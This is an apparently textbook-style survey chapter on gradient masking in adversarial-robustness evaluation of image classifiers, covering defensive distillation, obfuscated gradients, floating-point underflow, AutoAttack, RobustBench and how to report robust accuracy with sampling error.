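Adding non-linearity can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, replaced the top layer of a digit classifier with a Gaussian process, which is strongly non-linear. FGSM then caused far fewer errors, and 381 of 1,000 Carlini–Wagner attacks failed. But FGSM images made for an ordinary network caused more errors in the new classifier than FGSM images made for the classifier itself. An attack with full access to a model should do at least as well as one that uses another model's gradients, so some of the apparent robustness existed only because the attack missed errors it could have found.

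## Gradient masking and its causes

Gradient masking is any property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Strong curvature can mask gradients, as probably happened with the Gaussian process classifier, and so can rounding, random noise and very long computations. Some designers build such steps into their defences, but masking also develops in some models during ordinary training without anyone noticing.

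### Hidden errors and missing errors

A defence makes a classifier more robust if it increases the minimum distortion, which depends only on the classifier's predicted classes. Gradient masking leaves this distance roughly unchanged and affects only which adversarial examples an attack can find. Robustness and masking can produce the same attack results. The size of the gradient doesn't distinguish them either, because a robust classifier also needs a small gradient relative to its margin.

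Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives an example of a defense that blocks gradient attacks without removing the adversarial examples. It rounds every pixel up to a multiple of 1/255 before passing the image to an undefended classifier. The rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so its derivative is zero at almost every point and gives a gradient attack no direction to follow. But ordinary image files store each pixel as one of 256 values, which are already multiples of 1/255. Rounding leaves these images unchanged, so the classifier gives the same answer with or without it, and every adversarial example that can be stored in an ordinary image file still works.

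Goodfellow devised the example to criticize CLEVER, a robustness score that doesn't require running an attack. CLEVER uses gradients at randomly sampled points to estimate a lower bound on the smallest distortion that changes the classifier's prediction. On the rounded classifier, the sampled gradients would almost surely all be zero, so masking would make the score misleadingly high.

### Defensive distillation

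Papernot, Jha and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Their simplest example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the class of the most similar training example. Its output is constant until it jumps to another class, so it has no useful gradient. An attacker can build a smooth version of the classifier and attack that instead, and the resulting inputs often fool the original.

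Their more important case was defensive distillation, then one of the two most successful defences. It uses a temperature T, which divides the logits before the classifier turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T), summed over all classes j.

In defensive distillation, the designer trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives to the training images. A second network of the same size then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. Training divides the logits by the temperature, so the second network learns logits about 100 times larger to compensate. In use, it runs at a temperature of 1, which leaves the logits at that larger size. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the absolute values of the logits add up to an average of 5.8 for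 an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported the first results for distillation, using an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. With distillation, 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient size below 10^−40, compared with 8 without it. The paper took the small gradients as evidence that the network had become smoother and so harder to fool.

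Carlini and Wagner showed that the gradients had mostly just become too small to use. They divided the logits by T again, which restored the gradients, and simplified how the attack chooses pixels. The modified attack made the network assign the chosen wrong class to 96.4% of digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an undistilled network, the same attack succeeded on 86% of digits.

The stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* succeeded on every image. For the easiest target class, the average l2 perturbation rose from 1.36 to 1.7 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10, so distillation may have added a little real robustness. FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

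Papernot and colleagues bypassed distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. Their attacker sees only the classifier's predictions, uses them to train a substitute network, and attacks the substitute. FGSM failed when applied directly to a distilled network, but FGSM images made for the substitute fooled the distilled network at every temperature they tried.

Papernot and colleagues found a similar effect in adversarial training with a small budget. They trained a network on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15, then attacked it using FGSM with a budget of 0.3. The network misclassified 10.1% of images when the attack used its own gradients, but 38.5% when the attack used a substitute network's gradients. After training with a budget of 0.3, the two rates were 0.9% and 1.3%. They concluded that training against tiny changes only masks the gradient, while training against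 larger ones helps. The evidence that larger changes help is weaker than it looked, because both attacks took a single step and iterative attacks later broke networks trained on FGSM.

### Three ways to break a gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named three kinds of masking that follow directly from a defence's design: shattered gradients, stochastic gradients, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

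A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the model contains a non-differentiable step. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does every other value between 0.6 and 0.7. A small change to the pixel therefore either leaves the encoding the same or flips a digit, so the derivative is zero or undefined. A model using this encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' own attack, with a perturbation budget of 0.031. Accuracy fell to 0% when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner computed the gradient as if each jump were a gradual ramp.

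When adversarial training was added to the encoding, accuracy appeared to be 80% but fell to 30% under the better attack. With adversarial training alone, it was 47%. The encoding had weakened the attacks used in both training and testing, so the network learned from examples that were too easy.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. One defence resizes each photograph to a random width of 299 to 330 pixels and pads it to 331 at a random position, which allows 12,528 combinations. Each combination gives a slightly different classifier with its own gradient, and a perturbation that fools one may not fool another. Suppose a pixel's gradient entry is normally distributed over the combinations, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. A single random draw has the same sign as the mean 58% of the time, while an average over 100 draws does 98% of the time. The designers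 attacked a small fixed set of combinations and described a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Accuracy under their attack was 32.8%. An attack that averaged gradients over random draws reduced it to 0%.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long chain of computations before it classifies the image. PixelDefend "purifies" an image by searching for a similar one with a higher probability under a generative model. By the chain rule, the gradient through this search is a product of one factor per step. Over 1,000 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step gives about 10^−46, which a 32-bit number rounds to zero, while a factor of 1.1 gives about 10^41, which is too large for a 32-bit number. The designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed an attack on the whole system as impractical. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner avoided the long product by substituting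 an approximate gradient for the purification step, and accuracy fell to 9%.

Newer defences that purify images before classifying them can still mask gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that do this by compressing and reconstructing the image. For one compressor, replacing the gradient with random noise made little difference to the attack's result, so the real gradient was apparently no more useful than noise.

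### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness under white-box access, and none offered a certificate.

| Defence | Data | Budget | Gradient problem | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (l2) | Shattered | 0% |
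| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (l2) | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | None found | 47% |
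| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | None found | 15% |

Budgets are in the l-infinity norm unless marked otherwise, and the l2 figures are scaled for the number of pixels. Where a defence can also use adversarial training, the table shows the defence without it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* counts six of the seven defences that relied on broken gradients as completely defeated, including two that kept 5% and 9% accuracy. The seventh, Defense-GAN, was only partly defeated. It replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce, and the researchers found adversarial examples among the images that this network produces. A perfect search would return those examples unchanged, giving 0% accuracy, but the actual search is imperfect and alters them, so the best attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

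Local intrinsic dimensionality fits the count least well. It is a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its designers did not intend it as a defence. The case study defeated it with high-confidence adversarial examples made for the original classifier, without attacking the detector, so the result is little evidence about the detector's gradients. Nine papers from one conference also can't show how common masking is in general. Still, these papers had passed peer review, and most of the designers had tried to attack their own work.

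### When 32-bit arithmetic erases the gradient

A classifier can mask its gradient without any unusual component, just by having large logits. Most neural networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, which stores about seven significant digits. With two classes, the true class y and a wrong class k, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇J = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + p_k∇z_k.

In exact arithmetic 1 − p_y equals p_k, so the gradient is p_k(∇z_k − ∇z_y). It points in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, however small p_k is. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 − p_y rounds to zero long before p_k does, because the numbers that the format can store just below 1 are about 6 × 10^−8 apart, while near zero it can store numbers as small as 1.4 × 10^−45.

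Suppose that brightening a pixel by one unit raises the true logit by 3 and the wrong logit by 1, so that an attacker should darken it. The result depends on the logit gap, z_y − z_k:

| Logit gap | Stored p_y | Stored p_k | Exact gradient for the pixel | Computed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | −0.013 | −0.013 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.1 × 10^−9 | −4.1 × 10^−9 | +2.1 × 10^−9 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | −3.4 × 10^−48 | 0 |

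At a gap of 5, the computed gradient is accurate. At 20, p_y has rounded to 1 and the true class's term in the gradient is zero, so the attack follows only the term that raises the wrong class's logit. It brightens the pixel, which widens the gap in favor of the correct class. An attack that uses the sign of the gradient takes a full-sized step in this wrong direction. At 110, p_k has rounded to zero as well, so the attack leaves the input unchanged.

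The true class's probability rounds to 1 at a gap of about 17, and the whole gradient becomes zero at about 104. Some software and hardware round the very smallest numbers to zero to save time, which lowers the second threshold to about 87. Even at a gap of 15, below both thresholds, computing p_y − 1 in the usual order gives an error of about 17%. With more than two classes, the gradient vanishes completely only if the gap to every wrong class is large enough.

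The margin loss avoids this because its gradient, ∇z_k − ∇z_y, contains no probabilities. For the pixel in the table, the gradient is −2 at every gap.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identify rounding and underflow (numbers becoming too small to store) as key reasons why cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness. In their analysis, the error in the computed gradient depends strongly on the gap between the two largest logits. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 defence where nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD's estimate of robustness much more accurate.

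Designers can mistake a numerical failure in the gradient computation for a successful defence. One group proposed defending a network by pushing its units into saturation, where their outputs barely respond to their inputs. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, found that the gradients in such networks were either exactly zero or numerically unstable. Stabilising the gradient computation in a simple way made the attacks work again.

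### Ballot classifiers that nobody had defended

Large logits can also come from ordinary training. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Nearly all the networks were more than 99.9% accurate on clearly blank or filled bubbles. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the logit gap widens, even when every answer is already right, so training on such an easy task can make the gap very large.

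Mahmood and colleagues ran PGD on images of 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles. For a ResNet-20 they had trained only on clear bubbles, the first gradient was exactly zero on all 1,000 images. For a smaller convolutional network, it was zero on all 500 filled bubbles and on none of the blank ones. For a linear support vector machine, it was not zero on any image.

They traced one zero gradient by hand. The logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8, so the wrong class's probability was about 3.4 × 10^−43. Strict 32-bit arithmetic can still store that number, with little precision, so the zero must come from software that discards such small values or from later multiplications. A similar-looking image with a gap of 36.6 gave a non-zero gradient.

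They then ran APGD with the cross-entropy loss and with a modified DLR loss. The usual DLR loss needs at least three classes, so they kept only its numerator, which is the margin loss. Accuracy under attack at each budget was:

| Network | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, ambiguous marks in training | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
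| | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, ambiguous marks in training | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | Margin | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Margin | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |

A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so accuracy should never rise as the budget grows. At 255/255 the attacker can replace the whole image, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to 0%. The margin attack's results met both conditions, but the cross-entropy attack's results met neither.

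The last network shows that masking and robustness can occur together. At 16/255, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 100% because it had no gradient, but the margin attack also left it at 99.5%. The two attacks gave similar results at small budgets, but at 64/255 the cross-entropy attack overestimated accuracy by 50 points.

The two losses gave almost identical results for the support vector machine and one of the two transformer networks, so the zero-gradient problem did not affect all the ballot classifiers. Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to observe it in undefended classifiers.

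### Masking that appears during training

Gradient masking can still occur with adversarial training. Catastrophic overfitting causes it when the training attack takes only one step. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found a similar collapse with a multi-step attack in TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. The TRADES loss is the cross-entropy on clean images plus β times the largest difference that an attack can create between the classifier's probabilities on a clean image and on its perturbed version.

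Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, and changed nothing between runs except the random seed:

| Run | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

Square Attack uses only the classifier's outputs, so it has less information than PGD, yet it found far more errors in the unstable network. That network also had higher accuracy than the regular one, both on clean images and under PGD. A researcher choosing between them by PGD accuracy would have picked the one that was about half as robust.

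With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, the collapse affected all ten runs with batches of 128 images, seven of ten with batches of 256, and none with batches of 512. With β = 1 it affected every run, and with β = 6 at most one in ten. These counts include only networks whose accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square Attack, so they leave out milder cases.

In one unstable run, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes exceeded accuracy on clean ones, so the perturbations were helping the network. Li and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to the training attack, reaching weights at which gradient steps could no longer change the logits much. Some networks later recovered on their own, so the result can also depend on when training stops.

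Label smoothing is another unintended cause, and it inflated PGD accuracy in experiments by Ma and colleagues. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) puts it in a separate category because it involves no shattered, random or vanishing gradients. Checking for those three kinds is therefore useful but does not cover every cause.

Quantisation can also mask gradients. Quantised networks store their numbers with few bits to save memory and energy, and the rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that this masking gives a false sense of security, since an attacker can craft the perturbation on a full-precision model and then use it against the quantised one.

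Spiking neural networks have a similar problem because their units communicate through all-or-nothing pulses. Designers train them by replacing each pulse's derivative with a smooth substitute called a surrogate gradient. Testers commonly reuse the same surrogate to attack the network, which can make the attack ineffective, according to *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025). That paper's evaluation instead uses several surrogates and counts an attack as successful if any of them works. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, still regard gradient-based tests of these networks as unreliable and propose a surrogate that changes shape during the attack.

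### What a hidden gradient is worth

A defender can reasonably reply that security often depends on how much effort an attack takes. Someone who wants to get spam past a filter may give up if the standard attack fails, and may have neither the model's weights nor the skill to write a new attack. Secrecy can help too. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* acknowledges in a footnote that one of the broken defences, which rebuilds images from patches of clean ones, may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it does so. Papernot and colleagues found that more complex models and larger inputs increase the number of queries an attacker needs to train a substitute model.

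The extra work for an attacker can be small, though. Papernot and colleagues had Amazon's and Google's online services train digit classifiers, then built a substitute for each using 800 queries. Adversarial images made by running FGSM on the substitutes, with perturbations of up to 0.3, fooled Amazon's classifier 96.2% of the time and Google's 88.9%. Those classifiers had no special defence, but the same method also fooled classifiers defended with distillation. The work may also fall sharply once someone publishes a working attack, because later attackers can reuse the code.

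Gradient masking does not support a claim of robustness under white-box access, because adversarial examples can exist even when they are hard to find. A white-box attacker can also replace a rounding step with a ramp, average over the randomness or rescale the logits. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner add that artificially limiting the attacker's computation is not meaningful, since a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. A defender who wants credit for the extra computation an attack requires should state a threat model in which the attacker lacks the weights, and report how many queries the best known attack needs.

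## Standard attack suites and how to report their results

Any single attack can fail on a model that masks its gradients, and poor settings make failure more likely. An attack suite reduces both risks by running a fixed set of different attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as robust only if all of the attacks fail. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020 in the same paper as APGD and the DLR loss.

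### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack leaves the tester no settings to tune. It runs four attacks in this order:

| Attack | Runs per image | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 1 | 100 iterations |
| Targeted APGD with the DLR loss | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
| Targeted FAB | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
| Square | 1 | 5,000 queries |

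The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leave out 990 of the 999 on ImageNet. APGD searches for any error within the budget, and FAB searches for the nearest one. Square searches at random using only the classifier's outputs, so masked gradients don't affect it.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. This saves a lot of computation. One CIFAR-10 network, trained with extra unlabelled images, classifies 8,969 of the 10,000 test images correctly without an attack. One run of APGD with cross-entropy cuts that to 6,174, so the longer attacks can skip almost 2,800 images. The longer attacks lower the count only to 5,953. An image that no attack breaks has been through 1,900 gradient iterations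 and 5,000 queries.

When Croce and Hein ran each attack separately, the strongest one varied between networks:

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with unlabelled images (CIFAR-10) | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Bilateral adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
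| Jacobian regularisation (CIFAR-10) | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all (CIFAR-10) | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network (MNIST) | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

Targeted APGD was the most reliable attack, always within 12 points of the best single attack. Cross-entropy APGD fell behind by up to 89 points, Square by up to 70 and FAB by up to 59. On 19 of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, targeted APGD alone came within 0.3 points of the full suite. Square was the strongest attack on MNIST. For bilateral adversarial training, accuracy under the full suite was almost two points lower than under any single attack, because different attacks broke different images.

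When Pan ran the complete suite on networks trained to avoid catastrophic overfitting, the last two attacks, FAB and Square, found no errors that the two versions of APGD had missed. Pan takes this as a sign that the networks don't mask their gradients.

AutoAttack has a separate version for classifiers that use randomness. At each step APGD averages 20 gradients from the same point, and Square keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs of the classifier. This version uses untargeted losses, cuts Square to 1,000 iterations and leaves out FAB, whose adversarial examples lie too close to the boundary. Averaging 20 gradients may not be enough for a very noisy classifier. For the noisy gradient entry described earlier, whose standard deviation is five times its mean, the average has the right sign only 81% of the time.

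### Re-testing published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks and six randomised ones, taken from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic networks, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. The median drop was about 4 percentage points, but 13 networks dropped by more than 10 points and eight by more than 30. Some papers had tested only part of the test set, so sampling noise could explain a few of the smallest drops but not the large ones.

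The one exception was the locally linear network of Qin and colleagues, for which AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 52.84%, slightly above the 52.81% in the original paper. The original evaluation used a form of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 steps per image.

The re-test also changed the ranking of the defences. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 44.04% accuracy. Three later defences had reported between 58% and 69%, well above it, but under AutoAttack they fell below it:

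| Defence | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.35% |

The randomised networks did no better. Croce and Hein ran nine tests on the six networks, testing some at two perturbation budgets, and found lower accuracy than reported every time. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in seven tests and 25 points in three. One network's accuracy fell from a reported 47.6% to 9.9%.

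### RobustBench and its current leaders

RobustBench is a public leaderboard with a library of robust models. Its organisers require a public paper and the model's weights for each submission, and they run AutoAttack on the network at fixed budgets. If another attack produces a lower accuracy, the leaderboard also shows that result as the "best known" figure.

Croce and colleagues accept only defences that they think a standard suite can test fairly. They exclude three kinds of classifier:

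- Classifiers whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, for example because they round their inputs. Testers have to fall back on gradient-free attacks, which are usually weaker, or on attacks tailored to one model, which nobody can easily standardise.
- Classifiers that use randomness. Averaging gradients may not be enough to attack them, and their answer to the same image can change from one run to the next, so even the definition of robust accuracy is different.
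- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each input. Computing a gradient through that process is difficult or extremely expensive, and a good test usually needs hand-made losses.

They concede that these rules may bias the leaderboard and promise to relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded classifiers. An excluded defence isn't necessarily weak. For instance, adding random noise to inputs can make it possible to certify that a classifier is robust to perturbations up to a certain size.

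In April 2026 these were the highest robust accuracies, taking the best known figure for each network:

| Data | Budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, l-infinity | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, l2 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255, l-infinity | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255, l-infinity | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The l-infinity figures for CIFAR come from the RobustBench leaderboards. The other two come from the project's model library, which Croce and colleagues say omits a few networks on the full leaderboards. Undefended networks score 0% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at these budgets. The leading l-infinity network on CIFAR-10 dates from 2024 and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. In 2021 the leading figure was 66.56%.

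Two papers from 2026 report more than 73.71% on CIFAR-10, but neither result belongs in the same ranking as that figure. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% after adding a new final layer to the leading network. The layer's abrupt, discrete choices mislead gradient attacks, so Wang had to devise a special test for it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.6% without adversarial training, from a network that starts each computation in a random state. The paper uses the randomised version of AutoAttack, which lacks the targeted attacks. Those attacks usually find more errors on CIFAR-10. The paper presents the leaderboard's figures only as context for its own.

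### The dispute over fixed suites

RobustBench argues that adaptive attacks, which are designed for one defence at a time, take a lot of work and can't be standardised. It also argues that a fixed suite gives accurate results for most models that meet the benchmark's rules. A fixed suite also doesn't depend on how hard designers try to break their own defences. Designers had tested several of the defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* with their own adaptive attacks, but these defences still failed when outsiders attacked them.

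The opposing view is that designers end up optimising for any fixed suite, even without cheating. When they try many ideas and publish the one with the best AutoAttack figure, they select both for robustness and for anything AutoAttack misses. On this view, only an attack designed for the specific defence counts as evidence. The study that broke "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" faulted this reliance on standard tools.

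The leaderboards contain clear cases in which AutoAttack overstated robustness:

| Defence | Data | AutoAttack | Best known | Attack that did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 7.40% | Square with 30 restarts, plus APGD |
| Stable neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | APGD on a related network |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with an approximate gradient |
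| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | APGD with an approximate gradient |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | APGD with an approximate gradient |

MeanSparse is the most instructive case because it adds one operation to an already robust network, so we can compare each network with and without it. Under AutoAttack, the operation appeared to raise the accuracy of three networks from 73.71% to 75.28%, from 71.07% to 72.08% and from 42.67% to 44.78%. Under APGD with an approximate gradient for the operation, all three scored lower than they had without the operation. If AutoAttack had been the only test, MeanSparse would have ranked first on both RobustBench lists for CIFAR.

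AutoAttack displays a warning when Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. The leaderboard marks k-winners-take-all and the neural ODE as potentially unreliable, but none of the MeanSparse networks.

There is also evidence that the suite works well on more conventional networks. When its designers added another strong targeted attack on eleven CIFAR-10 entries, it lowered the measured robust accuracy by at most 0.13 points. One small network on the list has a verified robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack gives 32.64%, so the suite overstates its robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points. But that network was trained to be easy to verify. Most other entries have the same number in both columns, which is weak evidence because outsiders may never have seriously attacked many of them.

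Whether AutoAttack is enough seems to depend on the defence. For a deterministic network with ordinary components and adversarial training, AutoAttack's result is probably close to what a stronger gradient attack would find. If the defence adds a new operation, its designers should also run an adaptive attack and report the lower robust accuracy. Croce and Hein likewise present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack.

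### Counting the worst case for each image

A tester who runs several attacks has to count an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. Suppose attack A leaves 620 of 1,000 images correctly classified and attack B leaves 610, but only 580 survive both. The robust accuracy to report is 58%. The average of the two results, 61.5%, and the stronger attack's result, 61%, are both too high because they count some images as robust even though the tester has adversarial examples for them.

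If 620 of 1,000 images survive one attack and 610 survive another, the number that survive both could be anything from 230 to 610. Testers therefore need to save the outcome for each image rather than only the totals. They also need to count any image that the classifier gets wrong without an attack as a failure.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports accuracy of 51.07% under PGD with 100 steps and 52.22% under an attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss. Accuracy was 49.73% when an image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every one of the paper's own attacks. AutoAttack gave 48.10%, so combining the weaker attacks in this way closed only part of the gap between PGD and AutoAttack.

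### Sampling error

Robust accuracy on a sample of images is an estimate, even if the attack is perfect. If a share p of n randomly chosen images survives, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

A robust accuracy of 60% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.55 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points either way. With 10,000 images the interval extends about 1 point, and with 50 images about 14.

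Robust accuracy measured on a few images can differ from robust accuracy on the full test set. In a tutorial by Croce and colleagues, a network classified 58% of 50 images correctly under PGD and 52% under two APGD attacks. Under the full AutoAttack, which is stronger than either, the same network scored 59.53% on the whole test set. A stronger attack can't raise accuracy on the same images, so the 50 images must have been harder than average. Even on the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses to test ImageNet networks, the top two, at 59.68% and 59.56%, are only six images apart.

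Testing two classifiers on the same images gives a more precise comparison than testing them on separate samples. Suppose that under attack, A correctly classifies 600 of 1,000 images and B 620, with 30 images that only A gets right and 50 that only B does. The 95% interval for the 2-point difference extends about 1.7 points either way. With two separate samples of 1,000 images, it would extend about 4.3 points, and the result would be inconclusive.

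This interval accounts only for the choice of images. It doesn't account for adversarial examples that the attack missed, so the true robust accuracy can be well below the interval's lower end. It also doesn't account for differences between training runs. Habibi and colleagues report 76.63% ± 0.76, where 0.76 is the standard deviation over five separately trained networks. Papers should therefore state which kind of variation their error bars measure.

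### Budgets and settings

Results at several perturbation budgets are more informative than a result at one. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) studies defences that stop attackers from reconstructing training images, and reports AutoAttack results at several budgets on 1,024 images. Reducing training data leakage by one percentage point was associated with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the budget. A test at one budget would not have shown this variation.

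A sweep can take less computation than several full tests if the tester starts with the smallest budget and drops each image once an attack on it succeeds, since that attack also counts as successful at every larger budget. The exact budget is also worth checking, because some leaderboard entries used 0.031 in place of 8/255 (about 0.0314), which makes the test slightly easier to pass.

Researchers often change the AutoAttack suite to save time, so the name alone doesn't identify the test they ran. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses the name for three gradient attacks with ten steps and five restarts each, followed by 2,000 Square queries on image tasks. The gradient attacks therefore run for at most 150 iterations per image in total, compared with 1,900 in the standard suite.

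Wang also used a shorter version of the suite that left out FAB and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, among other reductions. The resulting accuracies were about 0.5% higher. For the leading CIFAR-10 network, Wang reports 74.1%, while the leaderboard lists 73.71%. Wang tested the original and modified networks with the same attack settings, so comparing results within the paper is much fairer than comparing them with the leaderboard. Still, the smallest reported improvement is 0.4 points, about the same as the effect of shortening the suite.

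Quoting someone else's figure can cause a similar error. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists a MeanSparse network at 62.12% on ImageNet, while RobustBench's model library gives 58.92%. The higher number is probably the original AutoAttack result, since the same defence shows gaps like this on CIFAR. The network would rank first on ImageNet with 62.12% but ranks third with 58.92%.

A complete report of the 58% example could read: "at most 58% robust accuracy (95% sampling interval 55% to 61%) on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images, l-infinity budget 8/255, attacks A and B, worst case per image." It should also give the accuracy without an attack and the following settings:

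- the software and its version, and the random seed;
- the loss, steps, restarts, target classes and queries for each attack;
- the number of draws per gradient, if the classifier is random;
- any adaptive attack, even one that found nothing new.

"Standard AutoAttack" with a version number can replace most of the second item, but only if the tester changed nothing.

### What the figure leaves out

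A robust accuracy figure applies only to the threat model it was measured under. In the tutorial by Croce and colleagues, an undefended CIFAR-10 network classified 74.4% of heavily fogged images correctly, while three networks trained against l-infinity attacks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unusually bad case for adversarial training, which helps on average across many kinds of corruption. By that average, one l-infinity network in the RobustBench library scores 82.8%, compared with 73.5% for the undefended network. RobustBench treats robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient for real security.

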